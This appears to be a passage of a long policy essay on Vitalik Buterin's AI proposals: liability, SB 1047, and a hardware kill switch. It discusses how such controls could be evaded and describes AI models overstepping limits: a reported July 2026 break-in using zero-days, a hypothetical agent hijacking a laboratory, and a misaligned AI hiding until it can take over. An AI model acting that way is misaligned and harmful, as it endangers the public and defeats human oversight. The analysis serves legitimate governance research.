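They differ most on the product delivered on Friday. The assistant has become the kind of agent that worried Buterin in January 2025, but it is far from AGI as he defined it in December 2024, because it would stop working soon after the electricity failed. Whether the programmer is still steering depends on how well she can judge a week's work from the result. She has a good deal of control if she tests the product thoroughly and can send it back, but if she can only see that it seems to work, the assistant has made most of the decisions.

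Buterin's definition of superintelligence could apply to any system in the table. The coding assistant might write such good code that the programmer's corrections make it worse as often as better. She would then add nothing, even if the assistant stopped after every line to wait for her approval. Chess programs already play far better than any human, but they do not start a game unless someone asks, and they could not keep a civilization going.

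The vanished-humans definition probably comes too late to serve as a warning. An AI could seize control while it still needed people to maintain the power grid, just as a dictator needs workers and soldiers. It could also do enormous damage without being able to survive the consequences. The definition is also hard to apply, because self-sufficiency depends on where people have installed a system as well as on its abilities. If humans still build and repair the power plants when they vanish, a very capable AI might not make enough robots before the power fails. Buterin avoids part of this problem by assuming that the AI has a robot body.

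The mecha suit test gives an earlier warning and is easier to apply, because a developer can measure how long a system runs between instructions. But time alone is a crude measure, since a program that backs up files every night can run unattended for years without threatening anyone. The threat depends on how much the system plans and decides for itself during that time, which Buterin's remark about complex plans describes more closely than the phrase "highly autonomous" does.

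### When the human becomes the slow part

Companies have a strong reason to build assistants that work for days without supervision, because customers will often prefer them to assistants that ask a question every ten minutes. Buterin himself predicted in 2023 that civilizations that let machines decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control. If he was right, the same is presumably true of software companies.

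The advantage of skipping human checks grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a job consists of ten changes to a program, and the assistant takes ten minutes to make each one and the programmer takes five minutes to check it. The job takes 150 minutes, a third of which is checking. If the assistant becomes 1,000 times faster, the job still takes about 50 minutes, and checking takes up all but six seconds of that. A rival that skipped the checks would finish in six seconds. It would also make more mistakes, so the checks may still be worth having where mistakes are serious.

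A brain-computer interface would not help much in this example, because it would save the programmer some typing but she spends most of the five minutes thinking. To think faster, she would need the later and stranger stages of Buterin's path, in which people change their brains or run their minds on computers. Even then, an uploaded human mind might be slower or less capable than one designed for the job from the start. Wiblin said in his introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview that he suspected merging with AI was a vain hope.

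In the interview, Buterin argued that the people building AI are "very far from profit-maximising actors". Many of them want to save the world, and especially to be the one who saves it. Offering them something more attractive to build may therefore change what they do, even without a change in the law. But their companies also have investors and competitors, and it takes only one serious competitor to build the more autonomous system.

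He also expected people to move up a level instead of dropping out. In art, he imagined AI alone producing work of the lowest tier, a person with AI producing the next, and big studios the one above. As AI improves, each moves up a tier, so AI alone can do what individuals used to do, and individuals can do what once took a studio. He had noticed that AI helped him most in areas where he was a beginner, such as making a browser extension, which he had not done for ten years. But this account assumes that people still add something. By his own later definition, superintelligence begins when they don't, and then they have no higher level to move to.

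The steering wheel idea is a better answer to the problem of speed, because people need not slow the work down if jurors can guide thousands of AI judgements by making a few dozen carefully. The method suits tasks such as dividing a pot of money, where the sample resembles the rest and a late correction does no harm. It would be much riskier for an AI that can take an irreversible action between two checks, because one bad decision outside the sample could do permanent harm.

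All this would take time, and Buterin was unsure how much there would be. He gave some weight to superintelligence arriving in five years, some to 50 and some to 500, so he thought it worth working on projects for each case. Even if it came in five years, he said, the slower projects would answer the question "what do you buy time for?" That is a fair defence of the merger as a goal, but on short timelines the three steps cannot work alone, because something else has to provide the time.

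### What he has said since

Buterin kept the distinction between tool and rival as AI systems became more autonomous. In August 2025 he criticized agentic AI and called for models that people can edit and for closer links with neurotechnology, according to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*.

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin responded to a suggestion that he should "work on AGI". According to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he disliked the phrase because it suggested doing what someone else would do two months later anyway, with the main difference being who ended up on top. He compared it to describing Ethereum as "working in finance". He wanted to choose a direction for AI that would keep humans from losing their freedom and power, whether to AIs or to other humans, and keep the world from blowing up.

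This only partly answers the objection about competition. If someone else would build the same system two months later, a talented person who joins the race changes very little and may do more good by working on something nobody else is building. That is a good reason for Buterin to stay out, but it doesn't slow down the people already racing.

Merging was still part of the plan, but he now presented it as optional. In the long term, some people might upload themselves or merge with AI to keep up with minds that think a million times faster. At least in Erdscribe's account, he did not explain what would protect those who declined. The 2023 essay's reasoning implies that they would be unable to match independent AIs, and perhaps people who had merged as well.

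Buterin's short-term proposals also let AI do more by itself than the mecha suit suggests. In one, a model on the user's own computer would propose Ethereum transactions and check what an application is actually doing before the user signs. He thought people were never going to read all that code themselves, so the old ideal of verifying everything had been impractical until AI could do the reading. The user still makes the final decision, but bases it on the AI's report. This is a sensible trade if the alternative is signing without any check, and running the model locally means that no company stands between the user and the answer. Running it locally does not help, however, if the model itself is unreliable or misaligned.

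Buterin went further by proposing that AIs trade with one another on Ethereum, with bots hiring other bots and putting down security deposits. An AI that earns money and hires others is some way from a tool that a person operates. He argued that without a shared economy, AIs could cooperate only inside a single organization that designed and ran all of them, which would concentrate power. He was apparently willing to accept more independent machines in exchange for less control by one company. AI can remain a tool without concentrating power if each bot answers to a person who can stop it, but that person is harder to find when bots hire other bots.

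By May 2026, Buterin was also concerned about what happens to the people who use AI tools. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the danger of relying too much on automated systems. It also discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom or agency, and suggests that active learning and independent thinking may become more important as AI improves. Building AI as a tool would not be enough if its owner stopped paying attention. The programmer in the earlier example could keep every formal power over her assistant but be unable to tell whether she should use those powers after a few years of approving its work without checking it.

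## What did the January 2025 essay concede about short timelines, and why did it prefer liability?

The criticism of his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers and advocates. They agreed that society could build his defensive technologies if strong AI were 50 years away, but they thought AGI was probably only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. They argued that defences would not be ready in time, so governments would also have to "slow down the bad" with regulations strong enough to upset powerful people.

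Buterin conceded in January 2025 that he had offered no specific way of doing this, "beyond vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence". He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in five years or fifty, and did not adopt the critics' forecast. Instead, he asked what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where AI is very dangerous and may be only five years off.

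He was still reluctant to slow technology down, partly because he thought that in a free world whoever cheats and keeps advancing will get ahead. He accepted that restraint can work for a time, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but not forever. So he looked for rules that would do little damage if the danger turned out to be smaller or further away than the critics feared.

### Why he distrusted rules like SB 1047

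Buterin's example of what could go wrong was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety before release, and made developers liable if they took too little care. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (train an existing model further). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole bill for his *Guide to SB 1047*, thought it was the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get.

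Many opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because even Meta's Llama 3 was probably under the $100 million threshold. The largest model in that family took 30.84 million hours of GPU time, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That comes to about $62 million at $2 an hour, and would pass the threshold only at a price above $3.24 an hour.

His own complaint was that the bill "overfitted", meaning it was tied too closely to how companies built AI at the time. He pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just trained a state-of-the-art model, V3, for only $6 million, and that with newer models such as OpenAI's o1, companies were shifting computing power from training to running the model.

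The $6 million covers much less than it seems to. DeepSeek (2024) multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Nearly all those hours went on pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The total excludes salaries, the purchase of the 2,048 chips in the cluster, and the earlier research and trial runs that helped DeepSeek choose its architecture, algorithms and data.

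*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports the number of hours, which some people also doubted. The paper used general formulas for the cost of training to predict about 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The $6 million is therefore believable as the price of one successful training run, but misleading as the cost of developing the model.

For Buterin's argument, though, the price of the training run is the relevant figure. The amended bill priced the computing power used in training at average cloud rates, and DeepSeek calculated its cost in nearly the same way. The bill also set a second condition, that training use more than 10^26 operations. By the paper's estimate, V3 used 2.9 × 10^24, about 1/34 of that threshold, and its cost was 1/18 of the cost threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two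 leading closed models.

That doesn't show that the bill would have let a dangerous model through. The bill was meant to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, and V3 had only caught up with products that companies had been selling for months. The problem would come later, when a model that could help kill thousands of people also cost $6 million to train.

An earlier version of the bill partly addressed this problem by also covering any model with abilities similar to those of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if its developer had used less compute. Legislators dropped this clause, and Mowshowitz said in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change severely weakened the bill. So part of the overfitting came from a late amendment, and a better-drafted law might have avoided it. But the clause would have been awkward to apply, because a developer would have had to predict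 a model's abilities before training it.

The problem in Buterin's second example is harder to fix with a better threshold. A model like o1 works through a problem at length before it answers, so its performance depends partly on how much computing the user pays for. A regulator who looked only at training would miss that two customers could get quite different abilities from the same model.

Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, warning that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones, according to extracts from Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. That is a weak reason to leave the large ones unregulated too. Buterin instead used SB 1047's weaknesses to look for rules that shared as few of them as possible.

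### Who should pay

The January 2025 essay's first choice was liability, under which people who cause harm can be sued. A liability rule doesn't have to mention a model's size or how its developer trained it, so legislators would not have to rewrite the rule each time the technology changed.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the economic argument for liability in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). If OpenAI sells a product, a customer's use of it may harm someone who had no part in the sale. Economists call this harm an externality, and the product's price does not reflect it. If whoever caused the harm has to pay for it, they have a reason to take as much care as the risk deserves. In a later interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the host introduces Weil as arguing that liability law may be the best tool for shaping AI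 developers' decisions.

Weil focuses mainly on the liability of companies that build AI, but Buterin preferred to start with users, because they decide what to do with a model and its developer often can't tell how people will use it. Users who had to pay for harm would want an AI that stuck to their instructions, so user liability would push development towards mecha suits. He also worried that companies held liable for their customers' actions might keep their models closed, demand identity documents, monitor users or block whole regions of the world.

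The forum post *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives a reason to start with the maker's liability instead. It describes an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake as they came in to land. The gear lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. Everyone blamed the pilots, but the mistakes stopped when somebody put a rubber wheel on the gear lever. Users of AI may be in a worse position than those pilots, because a model can respond differently to the same input, as the legal site Just Security points out. Making users pay therefore suits deliberate misuse much better than cases where the AI does something nobody asked for.

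Users may also be poor or anonymous, which makes them hard to hold liable. Buterin replied that the average customer of an AI developer has enough money to be worth suing, so developers would still want to sell products that don't get their customers sued. But he accepted that this was only a partial answer and that someone with more resources should also be liable.

Deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, are one group that could be held liable. Liability would give them a reason to watch for dangerous behaviour and cut off an agent that misbehaved. The usual objection is that an open model may have no deployer, since anyone can download and run it themselves. Buterin thought this was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. If they turned out to be open, he thought the rule would do little good but also little harm.

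Developers can make models safer before anyone else uses them. Buterin described their liability as a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, society may claim a share of it (he suggested 20%) for its own purposes. This is a reasonable way to protect open-source developers, but it could also reward a company for publishing a dangerous model, because giving up control would reduce its liability. Nobody could then withdraw the model.

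The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to any developer liability (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that a model's creator can no more prevent its misuse than a web browser's developer can, and that liability would leave only big businesses with well-funded legal teams able to afford to build general tools. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses instead, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained the problem with that approach to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). A system that helps a biologist find a new drug may also be able to hack computers or help someone make a dangerous compound, so rules for a single sector would miss much of what it can do. Bourgon thought the makers of such systems should have some liability.

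The last party Buterin considered holding liable was the owner or operator of any equipment that an AI takes over while carrying out a catastrophically harmful action. He thought this idea was under-explored and called it "very d/acc friendly". Anyone with computers or biological equipment would have a reason to secure them, which would also keep out human attackers. But the rule is harsh because the owner is a victim of the break-in and may never have chosen to use AI.

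### A hijacked laboratory

Suppose a small consultancy gives an AI agent a research goal. To achieve it, the agent breaks into a poorly secured laboratory, takes over the automated equipment and causes an outbreak that does $200 billion of damage. Nobody asked for this, but an expert could have estimated the chance beforehand at one in 10,000 a year. The expected damage is $20 million a year.

The table shows how each party would see the risk if it alone had to pay. The sums are invented.

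| Who is liable | The most it can pay | Its expected loss per year | What it could do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consultancy (user) | $1 million | $100 | Choose an agent that asks before it acts |
| The cloud company running the agent (deployer) | $1 billion | $100,000 | Monitor the agent and cut it off |
| The company that trained it (developer) | $50 billion | $5 million | Test the agent more before release |
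| The laboratory (owner) | $20 million | $2,000 | Secure its network and equipment |

If only the consultancy is liable, the victims share $1 million and get almost nothing. Even if all four pay everything they have, the victims recover only about a quarter of their losses.

The shortfall also weakens the incentive to be careful. None of the four can lose more than it owns, so each has reason to treat a $200 billion disaster as much smaller. For example, a safeguard that removed the risk for $10 million a year would be a bargain for society, but a developer thinking only of lawsuits would refuse it because it would save the developer only $5 million. The laboratory would not spend even $10,000 a year on security to avoid an expected loss of $2,000. The owner rule would work better on a large hospital or data centre, which has more to lose, than on the small laboratories that are probably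 easier to break into.

Buterin's reply about the average customer helps with smaller accidents. A bank that might have to pay $50 million for an agent's mistake would insist on a safer agent, and the consultancy could then buy the same one. The reply helps less when the damage exceeds what anyone can pay. Compulsory insurance would spread the cost and give insurers a reason to inspect the laboratory's security, but few of them would agree to cover $200 billion.

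The victims may also have trouble proving their case. If the law requires them to show that an operator was negligent, they have to explain what went wrong inside a complex, opaque system, as the forum post *Let's think about lowering the burden of proof for liability* notes. In this example, it would be much easier to show that the laboratory had left its network open than to find a fault in the model. The laboratory might therefore get most of the blame, although the developer could have done more to prevent the disaster and had far more money to pay for the damage.

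### The law in 2026

People can sue over some of these harms without any new law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that tort law, which lets people sue for harm, applies unless another law overrides it, and that no American law exempts software as a whole. But attempts to make American software developers explicitly liable have mostly faltered, and the European Union has walked back its own AI liability initiative.

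California replaced SB 1047 with a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis from July of that year, SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down a model, while the newer bill only asked them to disclose whether they had it. The committee's amendments also added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to the existing threshold for computing power. Buterin expected fixed thresholds like these to go out of date.

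The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants lawmakers to worry more about creating too much legal risk for AI. Its *A guide to crafting a liability regime* suggests that people worry more about giving AI too much immunity because they regret Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome. But Buterin also worried about excessive legal risk, and he warned against "putting liability everywhere" because small innovators benefit from being free of lawsuits.

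In July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had exploited several zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that defenders do not yet know about, to get secret information from the AI company Hugging Face. In response, the LessWrong post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposed a simpler scheme than Buterin's, in which whoever deploys an AI is liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves, under both criminal and civil law. It argues that regulation works best when it puts full responsibility on the single party most able to prevent the harm. Buterin's scheme gives more people a reason to be careful, but it also lets each of them blame another in court.

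Some replies to the post favoured strict liability, under which the responsible party pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. One commenter compared AI to farm animals, whose owners commonly pay for the damage they do, whatever the owners intended. Another argued that a company liable only for negligence may avoid looking for dangers, because a worrying test result could later be used against it. This is a good argument for strict liability in a field where nobody has settled what reasonable care looks like. A third favoured Weil's proposal to treat certain deployments of the most advanced AI as "abnormally dangerous activities", to which courts already apply strict liability.

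Others thought the post went too far. One wrote that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be "deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose. Another predicted that anyone deploying AI would set up a separate company to take the blame. If that company owned almost nothing, it would be in the same position as the consultancy in the laboratory example.

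Buterin's rule for owners would not have applied to Hugging Face, because the damage from the break-in was well short of a catastrophe. But if a similar attack led to one, the rule would punish a company for flaws it had no way of knowing about. Owners could still limit the damage by isolating their most dangerous equipment. As AI gets better at finding unknown flaws, though, owners can do less to keep it out, and it makes less sense to hold them liable for failing.

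### Harm that no court can repair

Courts usually act only after somebody has been harmed, but liability can still prevent harm, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to be careful before it releases anything. The threat works only if the company believes that it will still exist afterward, along with a court and someone to sue it. If an AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer no additional reason to avoid causing extinction.

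Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident leads to a lawsuit. Suppose each new system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, far more than any developer could pay. The expected damage is $1 billion per system. If one system in ten causes a smaller accident first, a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages each time, and developers would pay $1 billion per system on average.

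Punitive damages for smaller accidents are probably the best way to extend liability to disasters that nobody could pay for, but several things could prevent this from working. Judges would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and English courts mostly aim to put victims back in the position they were in before the harm. Courts also couldn't act until a smaller accident had happened, and a misaligned AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over wouldn't cause one.

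Timing is also a problem because large lawsuits often take years. If superintelligence is five years away, developers may finish building it before they learn from the first big judgment how much carelessness can cost them. The critics had asked for something that would slow dangerous work soon, and the threat of a lawsuit does that only for companies that already take it seriously.

Buterin also admitted that liability "does not solve" the problem of actors who are above the law, such as militaries. He considered militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expected any safety law to exempt a government's own military and the companies that work closely with it.

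Buterin called liability a stopgap, partly because anything that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. By then, many more people with little money to lose could cause a disaster, and the threat of a lawsuit would be less likely to deter them. He hoped that in the meantime liability would push people to adopt better defences against hacking, disease and manipulation. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would choose the soft pause.

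## What would the hardware soft pause do, and could it work?

Buterin saw the soft pause as a fallback in case liability proved too weak. Even then, he wanted the world to build the means of pausing first and use it only at a critical moment. AI companies would carry on much as before until then. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years to give people time to prepare.

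### How the switch would work

In the more advanced design that Buterin described, manufacturers would put a small, tamper-resistant trusted chip into all new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties.

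A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each week, the three bodies would sign a message saying that AI hardware may run that week. The component would check for all three signatures and shut the machine down if any was missing.

The same signatures would work on every machine because the message would not name any particular one, so the three bodies could not stop Google's data centres and leave an army's running. They might try to get around this by passing the signatures privately to a favoured operator and withholding them from everyone else. To prevent this, Buterin suggested an optional safeguard in which the hardware would also require cryptographic proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain, where anyone could copy them.

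The component would also need a reliable clock, because otherwise an owner could keep reusing last month's signatures. It would have to keep time by itself, since the common alternative, having each device send a fresh random number for signing, would make each signature work on only one device. The clock would also sit in a building whose owner might have a strong motive to slow it down. Engineers may be able to build such a clock, but Buterin did not discuss the problem, and much of the scheme's security depends on it.

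The 90–99% figure is roughly the share of the world's computing power that Buterin hoped to cover. The bodies could not choose this figure, because their signatures permit all the covered hardware to run or none of it. The remaining 1–10% would be in consumer devices, in countries that stayed out and in any older hardware without the component. A company whose machines all had the component would lose all its computing power. The bodies could spread the loss more evenly by signing in some weeks and not in others. For example, signing about one week in ten would cut computing on the covered hardware by 90%.

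### How much computing would be left

A year at 10% of normal computing power equals 36.5 days at full power. Two years at 1% equals 7.3 days, about what one week's signatures would allow. Either cut would make it very hard to train a leading model if nothing else changed. But researchers would keep finding ways to do more with each chip, and factories might keep making chips.

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, one chip does the work of 2.8 chips after one year and of eight chips after two years. The table shows the effect if algorithms kept improving at that rate throughout a pause and nobody added chips.

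| Cut | Length | Days of normal computing left | Days left, allowing for better algorithms | Capacity at the end, compared with before the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 year | 36.5 | 64 | 28% |
| 90% | 2 years | 73 | 246 | 80% |
| 99% | 1 year | 3.65 | 6.4 | 2.8% |
| 99% | 2 years | 7.3 | 25 | 8% |

The two ends of Buterin's range differ much more than they appear to. After two years, the world's capacity would have nearly returned to its earlier level under a 90% cut, but would still be less than a tenth of that level under a 99% cut.

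Epoch's estimate was also uncertain, ranging from 5 to 14 months. Two years after a 90% cut, capacity would be a third of its earlier level if the requirement halved every 14 months, and nearly three times its earlier level if it halved every 5 months. Research would probably slow down, because people test new algorithms by running them and would have far fewer chips. The table therefore likely overstates what would be left.

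Ending the pause would create another problem, which people in AI safety call an overhang. All the idle chips would restart in the same week, with better algorithms to run on them. Suppose factories had kept making chips during a two-year pause, doubling the number each year, and the new algorithms let each chip do the work of eight. With four times as many chips, capacity would jump to 32 times its earlier level. Without a pause, capacity would have reached the same level gradually. A pause therefore helps only to the extent that people use the time well or research slows down.

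Buterin thought that a year of the pause, spent in "wartime mode", could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That seems too optimistic. Companies developed the first Covid vaccines in under a year, when the previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, which is a large improvement but far less than a hundredfold.

The pause would also take away some of the tools people would want for building defences. In the same essay, Buterin listed present-day AI among the things that would speed up that work. Much of that AI runs in the data centres he proposed to switch off, so people would have to fix insecure software and design vaccines with whatever still ran on smaller machines.

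### Why he preferred it to other kinds of pause

Buterin thought the switch would do developers little harm until somebody used it. This is mostly right, since a weekly check is very little burden. But a company that could lose all its computing power at a week's notice would probably have to pay more to borrow money for a data centre, and would have a good reason to look for hardware without the switch.

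He also expected the switch to survive changes in technology better than SB 1047. AI quality had depended heavily on computing power over several generations, especially in early versions of a new approach. Cutting available computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could therefore decide whether a runaway AI won or lost "a fast-paced battle" against the people trying to stop it.

A weekly signature is rather slow for stopping a fast attack, though. If the AI attacked the day after the bodies had signed, it would have six more days with the world's hardware at full capacity. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one. A 90% cut might make it impossible to train a successor, but an AI that had already copied itself onto uncovered machines could keep running. The switch is therefore better at preventing the next system than at stopping one that has already escaped.

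The proposal leaves out consumer hardware to avoid "spy chips or kill switches" in people's laptops and harsh measures against small countries. Buterin thought having to go online every week would be annoying enough to stop governments from extending the scheme to consumers. This protection is weak because most phones and laptops already go online every day. A better one is that governments would have little reason to include these devices while they make up a small part of the world's AI computing power.

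That reason would weaken as small machines became more capable. Buterin expected laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years. At Epoch's rate, five years of better algorithms would cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 180, so a training run that needed all 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster would need about 11. Faster chips would reduce that number further, but probably not enough to train the model on one laptop. His five-year estimate is more plausible for running a dangerous model than for training it. Once laptops caught up, a government that wanted to keep the switch useful would have to consider the controls on laptops that he wanted to avoid.

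### Chips already sold

The component would go into new hardware, so it would not affect chips that companies already own. This matters less the faster the industry grows. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody retired old chips, hardware with the component would make up half of the total after one year, 90% after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6 years.

Buterin designed the scheme for a world in which superintelligence might be only five years away. If it took two years to agree on the component and start making it, three years would remain to sell it, and coverage would reach 87.5%, just short of his lower target. Faster growth would help, since new chips would make up a larger share of computing power sooner. If computing power tripled every year, coverage would reach 90% in 2.1 years. But companies would see the rule coming and might stockpile unrestricted chips.

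Governments could deal with the older chips by registering them and ordering their owners to switch them off in an emergency. Buterin noted that concrete proposals already existed for registering hardware and verifying its location. But such an order is a legal shutdown, and he distrusted those because governments could easily grant exemptions. For the first few years, the scheme would have to depend on legal shutdowns, which it was supposed to replace.

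### Who would hold the switch

All three bodies must sign, so any one of them could stop nearly all of the world's advanced AI, even by accident. Suppose each body failed to publish its signature once in a thousand weeks because of a technical fault or a legal dispute. The chance of an accidental shutdown would then be about one in seven each year. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would be about one in 6,400.

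But with a two-thirds rule, two bodies with military ties could outvote the one without. Buterin presumably required all three so that armies could not keep the hardware running by themselves. The bodies could prevent most accidental pauses by signing a month in advance, but a deliberate pause could then take up to a month to start.

The rule also makes a pause easier to start than to end, because any one body can start it by doing nothing, but all three must agree before the machines can run again. Buterin wanted the pause to last one to two years, but the component would not enforce that limit. A body whose leaders thought nobody should ever build superintelligence could make the pause permanent. One with more selfish leaders could demand money or political favours for its signature.

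Somebody would also have to judge when a pause was warranted. Buterin's condition was warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard this condition would be to apply. It was arguably such a sign, but a pause would have shut down thousands of companies that had nothing to do with it. Three bodies could easily reach different answers, and under Buterin's rule the most worried one could impose a pause alone.

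Political pressure might discourage the bodies from withholding their signatures. Every government with a large AI industry would want the signatures to continue, and would choose or fund officials who were unlikely to withhold them. The bodies would need to be independent enough to resist these governments and accountable enough for people to trust them with the power to halt an industry. Buterin's essay does not name any body that is both.

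### Armies and states that refuse

One critic called the proposal naive because nobody could enforce it without military force, which was not going to happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. He thought this one was less difficult than other pauses because the important decisions come before the dangerous period begins. After that, a state that wanted to cheat would have to manufacture new hardware, which would take months of preparation, rather than secretly flip some switches.

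The all-or-nothing signatures are a good answer to cheating during the emergency, because they make it hard to exempt an army once the chips are made. They are a weaker answer to states that refuse from the beginning. A government could order chips for its own army that lack the component, either openly under an exemption in the treaty or secretly from a factory it controls. Buterin hoped that random inspections would catch violations, but inspectors can visit only the sites they know about and are allowed to enter.

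The pause would also give states an unusually strong incentive to cheat. If the switch covered 98.5% of the world's computing power and one state had hidden the other 1.5%, that state would have only a tiny share in normal times, but during a pause it would have all the AI computing power still running. A deeper cut would make the pause more effective against a runaway AI but increase the advantage of a state that kept its machines on.

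### What exists already

A government might want to know where an AI chip is, what it is computing, and whether it may keep running. Location is the easiest to check. A chip can send a signed reply to a request from a nearby server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. In 2025, American legislators proposed requiring some form of location check on exported AI chips.

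It is much harder to find out what a chip is computing without exposing a company's secrets. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the technology to monitor data centres this way was still one to two years away in July 2026. Scott Alexander, who wrote the piece, had recently recommended grants to organisations trying to build it.

Buterin's switch would work regardless of what a chip is doing, which removes that difficulty, but manufacturers would have to build in a way to turn their products off. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, publicly rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would create a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection is fair, because anyone who could interfere with the weekly signatures could shut down a rival country's data centres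 along with their own.

### Export controls and racing first

Governments already regulated AI hardware through export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips. Buterin objected that these controls assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". The controls would do nothing if the side that wrote the rules built the dangerous system. They may slow a rival, but they also give the leading country more room to build a dangerous system first.

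Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the same approach further. By Buterin's account, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race to a decisive advantage in AI and then essentially force China to accept a limit on how many machines it could run. Buterin thought this could combine the worst features of a race and of centralized control. If the world had to limit computing power, he preferred to limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting them to agree.

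The practical advantage of Aschenbrenner's plan is that a country with a decisive lead can get an agreement that nobody would sign voluntarily. But to get that lead, the United States would have to rush to build extremely powerful AI, and rushing is much of what makes AI dangerous. If the winning system were misaligned, the negotiations with China would never happen.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a much more detailed alternative in July 2026. Plan A is a year-by-year story, running to 2040, of what could happen if the United States made only good decisions about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, it depends on an agreement between the United States and China that would hold even if each side tried as hard as it could to cheat. The two countries would take three steps:

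1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, and all of these are in the United States, China or places under their strong influence.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
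3. They move almost all chips, old and new, into licensed data centres where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.

This covers the chips already sold, which Buterin's component would miss. It also makes cheating less rewarding, because the licensed data centres keep running and a country that hid 1.5% of the world's chips would be competing against the other 98.5%. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage by itself.

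Plan A also slows AI down without switching it off. Companies would keep training and selling models under a limit on the models' abilities, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries would stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans and spend roughly ten years using those AIs to work on alignment and other problems. People would therefore keep the tools that Buterin's pause would take away. This creates a new danger, because the AIs doing the alignment research might be misaligned. Under the plan, guards, monitors and very limited data connections would keep them inside the data centres.

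Like Buterin, the AI Futures Project does not expect restraint to last. Alexander points out that the New START nuclear treaty was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on hardware a university can afford. Preventing that completely might take measures that look authoritarian. Plan A allows a decade or two before these problems become serious, while Buterin's remark about laptops implies about five years.

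Plan A's weakest point is politics. The story is meant to make China's behaviour believable, and it gives China a good reason to sign, because China is behind and an enforced tie would be an improvement. But the United States would be giving up its lead, and the story assumes a president wise enough to do so. Buterin's scheme faces the same difficulty, since a country that expects to win has little reason to build a switch that stops everyone. His scheme requires less than Plan A in normal times, however, and a government might more readily accept a switch it hopes never to use than foreign auditors in its data centres.

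### The case against pausing

Robin Hanson, the economist who shared a d/acc panel with Buterin in November 2024, has argued since a 2008 debate that AI will probably improve through many small advances at many competing firms, and he doubts that one system will suddenly leap ahead. If he is right, there may be no critical moment to use the switch. The three bodies would see a long series of ambiguous incidents, and a two-year pause would make little difference to a change that takes decades.

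Gradual progress would also make a pause easier to prepare, since manufacturers would have time to replace the old chips and the public would see more warnings. So Hanson's view counts against using the switch more than against building it. He also disagrees with Buterin at a deeper level, because he tends to think of advanced AIs as humanity's descendants, who may differ from us as much as we differ from our distant ancestors. Someone who sees them that way has much less reason to delay their arrival than someone who sees them as a rival species.

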